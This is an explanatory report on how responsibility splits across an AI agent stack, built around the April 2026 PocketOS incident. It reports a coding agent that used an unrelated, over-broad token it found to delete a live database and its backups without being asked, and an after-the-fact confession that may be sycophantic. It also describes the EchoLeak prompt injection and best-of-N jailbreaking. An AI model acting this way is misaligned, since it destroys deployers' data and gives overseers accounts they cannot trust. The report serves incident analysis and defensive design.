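# Which layer of an AI agent stack learns from a failure

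## The layers of an agent stack and what counts as learning from a failure

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by acting on other software, such as by editing files, running commands, filling in web forms or updating customer records. Its core is a foundation model, a trained AI model such as Claude or GPT that can only read text and produce more text. A second program, the harness, turns the model's text into actions, which often take effect on a service that a third company runs. Because different companies can own these parts, when an agent destroys something valuable, it may be unclear whose part went wrong or which company should change something.

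Agents of this kind are new. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent ones, 24 of which first appeared or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 or 2025.

The model provider is the company that trains the foundation model or serves it to others. The harness maker writes the harness. The hosting platform is the service where the agent's actions take effect, such as a cloud provider that holds a database. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and grants its access, and the user is the person who types the task. With coding agents, the deployer and the user are often the same. An affected party is someone who is harmed by the agent but had no part in running it, such as a shopper whose order disappears.

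### One instruction, followed through the stack

Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's computer. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows a single user request through it, for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project.

The harness puts the user's sentence at the end of a long list of text. The rest of the list contains the tools the model can call (one runs shell commands, another searches the web), standing instructions, a description of which folders are writable and when to ask for permission, any instructions the user has saved, and the name of the current folder. The harness sends the list to the model provider's server, which adds its own system message and arranges everything in the order the model requires.

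The model responds with more text. In Bolin's example, it is a request to run a command that prints the README. Nothing has happened to any file yet. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the list and sends the whole list back to the model. With the README now in its input, the model produces its next request. This repeats until the model returns an ordinary message to the user instead of a request, and one instruction can take hundreds of requests.

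So far everything except the model has been on one machine. Suppose the user asks the agent to publish the project's website, which a cloud company hosts. The model proposes a deployment command, and the harness runs it with an access key the deployer supplied. The cloud company's servers check the key, and a valid one works the same whether a person or a model wrote the command. The servers then replace the old site and return a confirmation. The harness puts the confirmation into the context, and the model writes that the site is live.

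The model keeps nothing between requests, so it appears to remember a conversation only because the harness resends the earlier text. Codex resends the full history with every request. Bolin explains that this is partly to support customers under zero data retention, a contract term under which the model provider does not keep their inputs and outputs.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) treats the model as untrusted, so its reply is "a request, not a decision". Harnesses check these requests with varying strictness, even within one product. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but the sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, so those tools must enforce their own limits.

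### A model inside a harness

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write this arrangement compactly as

$$\text{Agent} = H[M]$$

where a harness H runs a model M. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) has a plainer formula, Agent = Model + Harness, in which the harness is every piece of code and configuration that is not the model. The brackets are the better notation. A plus sign suggests that each part contributes a fixed amount, and Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of harnesses changes with the model inside them.

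Their formal version of the loop is worth having too, since it gives a precise place to each thing that a company might later change. At step t the environment (the files, databases and websites outside the agent) is in some state $e_t$ and gives off a raw signal $x_t$, say a page of error messages. With a goal $g$ and a stored memory $\mu_t$, one step runs

$$o_t = \text{Observe}(x_t, \mu_t), \qquad c_t = \text{Context}(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad e_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t).$$

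The harness converts the signal into a usable observation $o_t$ and builds the context $c_t$ from the goal, the observations so far and the memory. The model samples a proposal $y_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on $c_t$. The harness then selects what, if anything, to execute, so it can prevent a bad proposal from causing a bad outcome. The executed action is $a_t$, and the rule $T$ determines how the environment responds to it.

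Zhang and colleagues give the harness six jobs, two of which are observation and context. The other four are control, which covers when to retry, hand work to another agent or stop; action, which turns a proposal into an actual operation; memory, which keeps notes and files from step to step; and governance, which enforces permissions, budgets and checks.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes permissions from the sandbox. The sandbox sets the outer boundary, and permissions determine which actions inside it the agent may take without asking. Either can fail while the other works. For example, a flawless sandbox doesn't protect a live database that is inside it.

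### Who owns which layer

OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, writes its harness and hosts the virtual computer it works on, so it controls nearly the whole stack until the agent visits someone else's website. Anthropic owns two layers of its coding agent. Anthropic says "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." But the agent usually works on the user's machine, where it can run any command the user could.

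HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, owns a different pair of layers. Its Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models inside HubSpot's harness, and work mainly on a business's internal databases and tools, including HubSpot's own customer records. The business fills in the prompt templates and chooses which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues call the agent a joint product of the platform and the business user, and observe that neither fully controls or sees what the other contributed. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, acts on websites whose owners may have no relationship with Perplexity. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

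A product's owner can also change while the product stays much the same. Cursor was an independent coding tool that ran other companies' models in its own harness until SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought it in August 2026. OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cutoff. Cursor has since become Grok Build. It keeps its old harness, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), and its terminal version can run models from Anthropic and Google. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were still available in early December, with no new end date. So whether a Grok Build user's model and harness come from one company or two depends on which model the user picks from a menu.

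In the extreme case, each layer has a separate owner. When a coding agent deleted the database of the software company PocketOS in April 2026, four companies each owned part of the stack.

### Incidents, near misses and causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. Under the OECD's own definition, the harms that count are injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

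A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if something had not stopped it, such as when a model proposes deleting a live database and the user reads the approval request and declines. Authorities disagree on whether to count near misses as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the OECD and the EU's AI Act restrict incidents to harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm. They add that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Leaving out near misses discards useful evidence, because the model's proposal is the same whether the user approves or declines it, and a near miss provides that evidence without the loss. The OECD has a separate term, hazard, for anything that could plausibly lead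 to an incident. This is broader than a near miss because it also covers standing conditions, such as an access key with far more permissions than its job requires.

A root cause is a condition whose removal would prevent the whole class of failure. A contributing cause made the failure more likely or the damage worse, but removing it alone would not rule out that class of failure. Neither has to be the last thing that visibly went wrong. The slides of *Learning From NASA Mishaps* describe a common mistake in which investigators identify the part or person that failed, name the immediate cause and stop there, so the underlying causes go on producing similar accidents. The remedy is to keep asking why each event occurred and which control or barrier failed to stop it.

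Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes to the system and left the machine unusable. The immediate cause of such an accident is a command, but a full explanation also covers why the model proposed the command, why the harness ran it, and why the account had the authority to change the system. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes into system factors (training, the system prompt, the harness code), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent came across) and cognitive errors, which are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The cognitive error is the closest of these to the damage and arises from the other two kinds of factor.

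An accident can have more than one root cause. This kind of accident could not happen if the account had no authority over the system, or if the harness blocked every such command. The account's authority and the missing block in the harness are therefore both root causes, and different companies may control them. A vague task description would be a contributing cause, because a clearer one would make the accident less likely but not rule it out. Identifying root causes is a poor way to assign blame, since each company can correctly point to one in another company's layer, but it is a better way to list who could act.

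What counts as learning from a failure also depends heavily on how broadly the class of failure is defined. Preventing agents from deleting a particular file is easy, but preventing them from taking irreversible actions that nobody approved is much harder. A company that does only the first can truthfully say that the failure will not recur. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the related question of whether repeat occurrences of one failure should count as one incident or many.

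### Five steps that an outsider can check

NASA's procedure for mishaps and close calls runs from discovery through the completion of corrective actions and includes writing lessons learned. A similar sequence works as a test of whether an agent has learned from a failure. Learning takes five steps, and each leaves evidence that an outsider could ask to see.

1. Someone notices the failure. The evidence is a dated alert or complaint. Automatic monitoring is not enough: Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.
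2. Someone finds the cause. The evidence is a named condition, with a reason to think that removing it would prevent the class of failure.
3. Someone changes something, such as the model's weights, the harness code, a permission or a default setting on the hosting platform.
4. A test shows that the failure no longer occurs. The usual form is a regression test, which recreates the past failure and runs again after every later change.
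5. Others exposed to the same cause hear about it. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a flaw in one model can lie beneath many products at once.

Testing a fix is hard because the model's proposals vary randomly between runs. If a model proposes a destructive command in one run out of a hundred and nothing has been fixed, there is still about an 82% chance that twenty reruns will all be clean. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a hundred with 95% confidence takes roughly 300 clean runs. A rule in the harness that blocks the command is easier to test because it does not depend on what the model happens to propose.

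Telling others is the easiest step for a company to skip without its own customers noticing. A harness maker that quietly patches its product may have protected everyone who uses it, but the flaw remains in every other company's harness that shares it.

### Learning, repairing and apologising

A layer learns when its own design or weights change. M changes when the model provider retrains the model, and H changes when the harness maker alters what the harness shows the model or allows it to do. T changes if, for example, the hosting platform starts keeping deleted databases for a week, so the same action has a milder effect. The deployer can change its own settings in the harness and the keys it hands out.

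Restoring a backup repairs the environment but leaves the same model, harness and platform in place, so they can do the damage again. The restoration matters enormously to the people who lost the data, but it does not count as learning. Claude Code has a small version of this built in, copying each file before editing it so that the user can rewind. After rewinding, the agent is just as likely to make the same edit from the same starting point. The copies cover only files, and Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that the harness cannot checkpoint actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

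An agent's apology in a chat changes even less, though it can look very much like learning to the user. In the notation, it is one more $y_t$, text from the same unchanged model, even if the agent admits the mistake, quotes the instruction it broke and promises never to do it again. The harness adds the apology to the history and sends it with the next request, so the rest of that conversation may well go better. But each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window and no history from earlier ones, and other users' sessions never contained the apology. The agent's account of what went wrong may give an investigator a useful lead, but nobody has yet checked it, changed anything or warned anyone.

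Saved memory is hard to classify. Claude Code can write notes to a file and load the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever comes first, at the start of later sessions. The user can also put standing rules in a project file. A note that forbids deletions on the live database alters the context $c_t$ from then on, which is a durable change on the deployer's side. The change is weak because the model reads the note as ordinary text and can still propose the deletion, whereas a permission rule would stop the harness from running it. The note also protects only the people whose sessions load it, and Anthropic's model and harness remain unchanged for everyone.

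## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026, followed through four companies

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups attached to it. The agent was Cursor, then an independent product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. In the agent stack, PocketOS was both the deployer and the user, Cursor was the harness, Anthropic was the model provider, and Railway was the hosting platform.

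Reporters confused the companies' roles. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) described Cursor as operated by Anthropic, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) described it as Railway's code editor. A reader who wanted the fault fixed could easily have complained to the wrong company. Nearly all the public evidence comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and from Railway, and both have something at stake.

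### How a staging task reached the live database

The fullest account is Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post on X that other sites have copied. The agent was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the software where developers test changes before customers get them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume.

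A volume is storage for data that has to last. Railway's *Using Volumes* explains that a volume appears to programs as an ordinary folder. PocketOS's live database kept its files on a volume, so deleting the volume deleted the database.

To delete a volume, the agent needed an access token for Railway's API, which lets other programs give Railway instructions. A program with a valid token can do anything that token permits. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and he says he had no idea it could delete volumes. The agent used it to send a single request naming the volume to delete. Railway's servers deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, which by Crane's count took nine seconds.

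Neither Crane nor Railway explains exactly how a job in staging came to affect production, the live environment. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is that volume in one environment. The agent's request named a volume but no environment, so it may have deleted both the staging and live copies. Railway's official reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, nearly confirms this by saying that humans can tell staging from production even when the API treats them the same.

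Crane also doesn't say whether anyone at PocketOS had allowed Cursor to run commands without asking. If so, the missing approval was partly the deployer's choice. If not, either somebody approved the request or Cursor's own check failed. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails that can stop destructive commands, but he doesn't make clear whether PocketOS had them switched on.

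A token's scope is what it permits, and Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower scope was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab listed four kinds. An account token gives access to everything the customer has, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token can be limited to a single environment of a single project. An OAuth token is for outside apps and carries only the permissions the user grants. PocketOS's token was an account token. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

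Both have a point, because account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, whereas Crane wanted a limit on what a token could do there. A token for managing a live service's web addresses presumably has to work in the live environment. In September 2026, a customer, 0xsikipon, reported in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that project tokens could create and delete volumes. So the narrowest ordinary token for Crane's job might still have been enough to destroy the database. OAuth does restrict actions. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a support thread started by brezzy1337, a Railway employee explained that an OAuth token needs an administrator permission to delete a service, and that personal tokens bypass the check.

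The backups disappeared from view along with the volume. Railway had warned of this in its documentation, under "Caveats": "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." A customer, tlonny, had worried in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* about accidentally wiping the live volume and losing the backups too. The advice in that thread was to keep a copy elsewhere, but PocketOS had no recent, usable copy elsewhere.

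### What PocketOS lost, and for how long

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. Crane's post places it on a Friday afternoon, one day after an announcement that Railway made on 23 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also give 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gave "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Leib called Sunday the day after the incident, which would also put the deletion on Saturday.

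The accounts of the damage conflict mainly because people wrote them at different times. When Crane posted on Saturday, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Bookings and sign-ups from those three months were missing, and rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

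On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows the announcement dated Monday, probably because of time zones. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware described the restoration as "apparently in full". The evidence for a full recovery is the word of the two companies, but they had fallen out in public and had little reason to agree on a falsehood. Little or no data therefore seems to have been permanently lost.

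Early summaries still give the earlier account. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry, records a "30-hour outage" and "significant data loss". Thirty hours is roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's post, not how long PocketOS was offline or how long its data was missing, which was about two days.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Crane agreed. Yet Crane had tagged Cooper and Abdelwahab on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Crane quotes a reply from Cooper, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible", but later in the same post complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, and the two are hard to reconcile. The rental companies spent Saturday doing emergency paperwork while Railway held a usable copy of their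 records.

### What Railway changed

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a live database through the same API call. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong volume while trying to fix a conflict between two. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, Railway's website for managing projects. The employee did not mention the offsite "disaster backups" that Abdelwahab later described. A bot later marked the thread as solved.

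That thread weakens part of Railway's explanation. Abdelwahab and Cooper both blamed a "legacy" endpoint, an old route into the system that lacked the newer protection. But the employee had treated the same behaviour as normal, quoting Railway's documentation. Railway's *Changelog* lists the restoring of deleted volumes in August 2025, so for about eight months Railway protected users who deleted volumes by clicking a button but not software that deleted them through the API.

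Railway closed that gap within days of the PocketOS deletion. Volumes deleted through the API now stay recoverable for 48 hours. Railway's *Changelog #0288*, the release note of 1 May, explains that the change was made because an AI agent had deleted a production database with a token from a developer's machine. Railway also delayed deleting the backups, and Abdelwahab promised to review how customers choose a token's scope.

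In the notation used earlier, Railway changed T, the rule for how the environment responds to an action. The change covers every Railway customer, whichever agent they use. It does not change the model (M) or the harness (H), so the same agent could propose the same deletion again, and on a platform without an undo the data would be lost.

Abdelwahab wrote that "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is fair for the immediate, irreversible deletion of a volume through the API, but not for the wider class of failures in which an agent destroys live data that nobody asked it to touch. In May, a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, made clear that the 48-hour window doesn't cover wiping a volume, which empties it without removing it. In August, Railway still warned that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Railway's API documentation also described volume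 deletion as permanent, so a customer who read only that page would not know that a deleted volume could be recovered.

Customers also have only 48 hours to undo a deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, that time runs out on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Railway emails the customer a restoration link, but someone has to read the email over the weekend to use it in time.

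Crane had asked for more than this. He made five demands of companies that connect agents to live systems:

1. Destructive operations should need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person.
2. Customers should be able to limit tokens by operation, environment and resource.
3. Backups should not be in the same volume as the data.
4. Platforms should publish how quickly they will recover lost data.
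5. Instructions to the model should never be the only safeguard. The API and the token system should enforce the limits.

Railway responded to the first demand by offering an undo. This is reasonable because scheduled scripts also call the API, and a mandatory text message would stop them all, while an undo wouldn't interrupt them. But an undo only works if someone notices the damage in time, and it can't reverse actions other than deletion, such as leaking the data. A confirmation could prevent those actions if the person reads it before agreeing.

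Railway's documentation does not show that the company has met the second demand. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token "can perform any API action you're authorized to do". A recovery option that Railway released in May partly meets the third demand by keeping its archive in a separate storage bucket, though Railway did not present it as a response to PocketOS. Abdelwahab offered no recovery deadline. The 48-hour rule meets the fifth demand for one operation, because Railway's servers apply it regardless of what the model has read.

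Abdelwahab also promises in the post's title that guardrails fix the problem. Railway has a product called Guardrails, but its two policies at the time restricted public web addresses and public network connections, and neither would have stopped the deletion. Railway's own AI assistant must stage destructive changes for a person to review, which looks like a more useful safeguard. In May the assistant proposed replacing a customer's database volume, but a bot's reply to danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, indicated that the change had never gone through.

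### The agent's confession as evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, without checking this or reading Railway's documentation. It concluded, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane treated the reply as testimony, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing", and most headlines presented it the same way.

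The agent's reply is weak evidence of why it deleted the data. The model keeps nothing between requests, so it could only write a reply that fitted the conversation so far, which by then included the deletion and a question from an upset user. Live Science pointed out that AI agents can be sycophantic, telling users what will please them, and most people whose company's data has just been deleted want contrition. Other agents have responded similarly. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's coding agent attributed a deletion in July 2025 to panic, and *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described an apology from a Claude Code agent that had deleted 48,000 files.

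An investigator with the trace could use parts of the confession as leads. The trace would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it. The agent's claim that it guessed is harder to test, because the trace would contain the assumption only if the model wrote it down before sending the request. If it didn't, the claim is just an explanation that fits the facts, and Crane might have received a different one by asking a different question. Crane published the command and the confession but not the steps between the credential mismatch and the deletion, which would be better evidence. Landymore, writing for Futurism, noticed how heavily Crane's account relied on the AI's own words.

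The confession is also a poor guide to the causes. It omits the token, although searching unrelated files for one and then using it was arguably the most alarming thing the agent did. It also omits the lack of an undo and what happened to the backups. Someone who relied on the confession alone would conclude that the agent should be more careful, and would miss everything that Railway later changed.

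Even the agent's admission of guilt is overstated. One of the rules it quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands", but git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. The agent argued that the deletion was far worse than anything the rule named. That is sensible as ethics, but the written rule still didn't cover the deletion, and Cursor could fix the rule more easily than it could make a model careful.

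Railway's explanation of the agent's motives deserves the same caution. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. But Railway's servers received one authenticated request, which could not have shown why the agent sent it.

### What each company saw, said and changed

None of the four companies has published a full trace, so the second column of this table is inferred from each company's place in the stack. What Cursor and Anthropic actually kept would depend on their agreements with the customer.

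| Company | What it could see | What it said publicly | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (deployer and user) | The task, the chat, its own files and settings, and the effect on its customers | Crane's post and interviews, including confirmation of the recovery | Restored its data; announced no change to its tokens, agent permissions or backups |
| Cursor (harness) | The instructions and context it gave the model, the commands it ran and their results | No known statement | Nothing publicly linked to the incident |
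| Anthropic (model provider) | The text sent to Claude Opus 4.6 and the commands the model proposed | No known statement | Nothing publicly linked to the incident |
| Railway (hosting platform) | The request, the token, the volume and the backups, but not the task or the chat | Cooper's statements, Abdelwahab's post, a release note and support replies | Made API deletions reversible for 48 hours, delayed the deletion of backups and put token design under review |

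Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Live Science also asked Anthropic. After the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware noted that neither company had commented. Neither is known to have commented on PocketOS since. That does not prove they did nothing, because either could have made such deletions rarer in an ordinary release, and an outsider could not connect the improvement to PocketOS.

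Crane, the harshest public critic of the incident, put little pressure on Anthropic. He called the case a failure of Cursor, of Railway and of the backup design, and left the model's share of the responsibility for a later post. His one demand about instructions to the model also asked for enforcement in APIs and tokens. He directed most of his proposals at the hosting platform, which is where the known changes happened.

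### The five steps, company by company

Railway gets furthest through the five steps. It learned of the failure from an angry customer, though it could have learned from antjanlaban eleven days earlier. It then named specific causes and changed its API. It has not published a test of the fix, so the fourth step is missing. Abdelwahab describes a test suite that runs continuously, but it covers Railway's own assistant, which an outside agent with a stolen or forgotten token doesn't use. Customers can test the fix themselves by creating an empty volume, deleting it through the API and trying to restore it. The undo involves no model, so one successful restore is good evidence that it works. For the fifth step, Railway told its customers through the blog, the release notes and the support forum, though its API documentation lagged behind.

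PocketOS noticed the failure within minutes and did more than anyone else to warn others. Leib counted more than 6.8 million views of Crane's post, which urged Railway's customers to check their token scopes and keep backups elsewhere. Crane examined his suppliers' part in the failure thoroughly but said little about his own company's. He wrote that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. That is a reason to change how PocketOS stores tokens, but he announced no such change and no test. He told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day.

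The public evidence for Cursor and Anthropic stops at the first step. Reporters had told both companies about the deletion by the end of April, and neither has named a cause or announced a correction. Cursor could widen its rule beyond git, or have the harness block requests that delete cloud storage until the user approves them. Anthropic could recreate the situation, with a credential mismatch in staging and a powerful token in an unrelated file, and count how often its models use the token. Recreating it faithfully would require the trace from PocketOS or Cursor, and neither has announced sharing it.

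## What each layer records and what it cannot see

No single company could have produced a full trace of the PocketOS run. An investigator would have to collect pieces from all four companies and fit them together. They would also have to act quickly, because some companies delete their piece within a month. Others never store theirs at all.

### The evidence that would test each cause

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and ask what information would confirm or rule out each one. System factors, the flaws built into an agent, show up in the system prompt, the harness's logs and the developer's record of recent changes. To check for contextual factors, an investigator needs the user's prompt, the web pages and files the agent read, and details of its tools. Cognitive errors leave less evidence, and without rerunning the agent, an investigator can check for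 them only in the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps.

Several cognitive errors could have led to the PocketOS deletion. The agent may never have looked up what the volume held. It may have looked and misread the answer, read it correctly and gone ahead anyway, or meant to name a different volume. Railway would have received an identical request in every case, but the corrections differ. A harness that fetched a volume's details before any deletion would help an agent that hadn't looked, but not one that knew what the volume held and deleted it anyway.

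Ezell and colleagues ran into this problem with EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the malicious text, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and complied. Without the logs, the model's reasoning and the details of the patch, outsiders can't judge how much risk remains.

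Complete logs can contain personal data and trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks. By default, an incident report should give the exact versions of the model and the system around it, along with runtime settings such as the random seed. It should also describe each tool, including what the tool lets the agent do and what credentials it needs, and provide the relevant logs with the sensitive parts removed. The company should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, including the model, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers. For each tool, it should also record how the agent gained access, what errors occurred, and the tool's state before, during and after use. In the PocketOS case, the record of how the agent gained access matters most.

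These recommendations are for developers and deployers and include little about the hosting platform, although Railway knew more than anyone about the state of the deleted volume and which copies of it survived.

### What each company can see

The model provider receives the assembled context with every request and generates the reasoning and the reply. It learns what happened next only if the harness sends that information back. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered had gone through, or whether a person later checked the work of an agent that seemed to act alone. It believed that many apparent data thefts were tests. Its estimate that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible is therefore Claude's judgement, based on the limited context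 that Anthropic could see. In that context, a request to delete an empty volume could look much like one to delete PocketOS's database.

Only the harness handles both what the model proposed and what actually ran. Its record of a run doesn't automatically reach the harness maker. Claude Code, for example, stores session data on the user's machine for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. The deployer may therefore hold the best record of the run without knowing it. But the agent works on the same machine, and if it can run any command the user could, it may be able to delete the record.

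The harness also records approvals. Claude Code can log whether a saved setting, a script or the user allowed each action. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. For those sessions, the log can show only that a setting allowed each action, because nobody approved the actions individually.

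The hosting platform can record which token was used for a request, what operation was requested and when the request arrived. CloudTrail, the audit service for Amazon's cloud, by default keeps 90 days of records of operations that manage a customer's resources. The platform may also have the state of the data before and after the request. It doesn't have access to the task, the agent's reasoning or the approval.

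The deployer knows what each credential was for, how it configured the agent and what the damage cost. Only PocketOS and its customers could work out which bookings were missing. But a deployer can't see a system message that the model provider adds on its own servers, or the inner workings of the hosting platform.

In the matrix below, "none" marks a gap and "part" marks an incomplete view. The entries describe a typical arrangement with a separate company at each layer.

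| Evidence | Model provider | Harness | Hosting platform | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context given to the model | Full | Nearly full; may lack the provider's own system message | None | Part: its own instructions and files |
| Raw reasoning | Full | Part: a summary or encrypted text | None | Part: any summary the harness displays |
| Proposed actions | Full | Full | None, unless they reach its servers | Part: what the screen or transcript contains |
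| Approvals and refusals | Part: whatever the harness sends back | Full | None | Part: its settings and its users' memories |
| Commands and results | Part: whatever the harness sends back | Full | Part: requests to its own service | Part: local files and transcripts |
| Authenticated request | Part: the text of the command | Part: the command and the reply | Full | Part: any audit log the platform provides |
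| What the credential permits | None | None | Full | Part: what the platform explains |
| Why the credential exists | None | None | None | Full |
| Data before and after | None | Part: what the agent looked up | Full for data it hosts | Part: its own copies |
| Harm to people and businesses | None | None | Part: loss of hosted data | Part: affected parties know the rest |

No column is complete, so no company could reconstruct the run from its own files alone. The row for the credential's purpose shows why Railway could not have recognised the misuse from its records. The token was valid, and only PocketOS knew it was meant for managing web addresses.

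### How long the text survives

The matrix describes what passes through each company, but much of it is not kept for long. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Its Responses API, the interface Codex uses to reach the model, also stores responses for at least 30 days by default. Under zero data retention, OpenAI leaves customer content out of the monitoring logs and ignores any instruction to store responses, except for certain features and images that may show child sexual abuse.

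Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days by default. Its newer *API and data retention* says it does not retain prompts and outputs by default for most models. Both could be true if Anthropic usually deletes the text well before 30 days, but an investigator shouldn't count on finding it.

If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation for breaking its usage rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Even under zero data retention, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Anthropic can therefore have classifier results for a conversation whose text it no longer has.

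Who holds the records, and for how long, depends on the product as well as the company. Organisations can retrieve transcripts of local Claude Code sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API, and Anthropic stores those transcripts for six years by default, except for sessions under zero data retention. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data and holds whatever the rules require it to keep. An investigator then has a fifth company to ask, because the company that trained the model is not the one that holds its inputs and outputs.

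A harness maker's privacy setting adds another set of terms. Cursor had a Privacy Mode, but users could also connect to a model with their own API key. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models* explained that those requests fall under the user's agreement with the model provider rather than Privacy Mode. A user who turned on Privacy Mode could easily have assumed that nobody was keeping the prompts.

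### The 30-day rule for Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, which it calls covered models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A system that checks each request and then discards it could miss the pattern.

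The rule affected only organisations that had zero data retention. To reassure them, Anthropic limited access to the retained conversations. By default, none of its staff can read them, and a small group of approved reviewers can do so only through a controlled process, such as after an automated flag. Anthropic logs every access, and the reviewers cannot alter the logs.

Many customers objected anyway. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that privacy rules had prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of them. Anthropic acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found the policy difficult. Storing data with another company meant they had to update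 contracts and notify their own customers.

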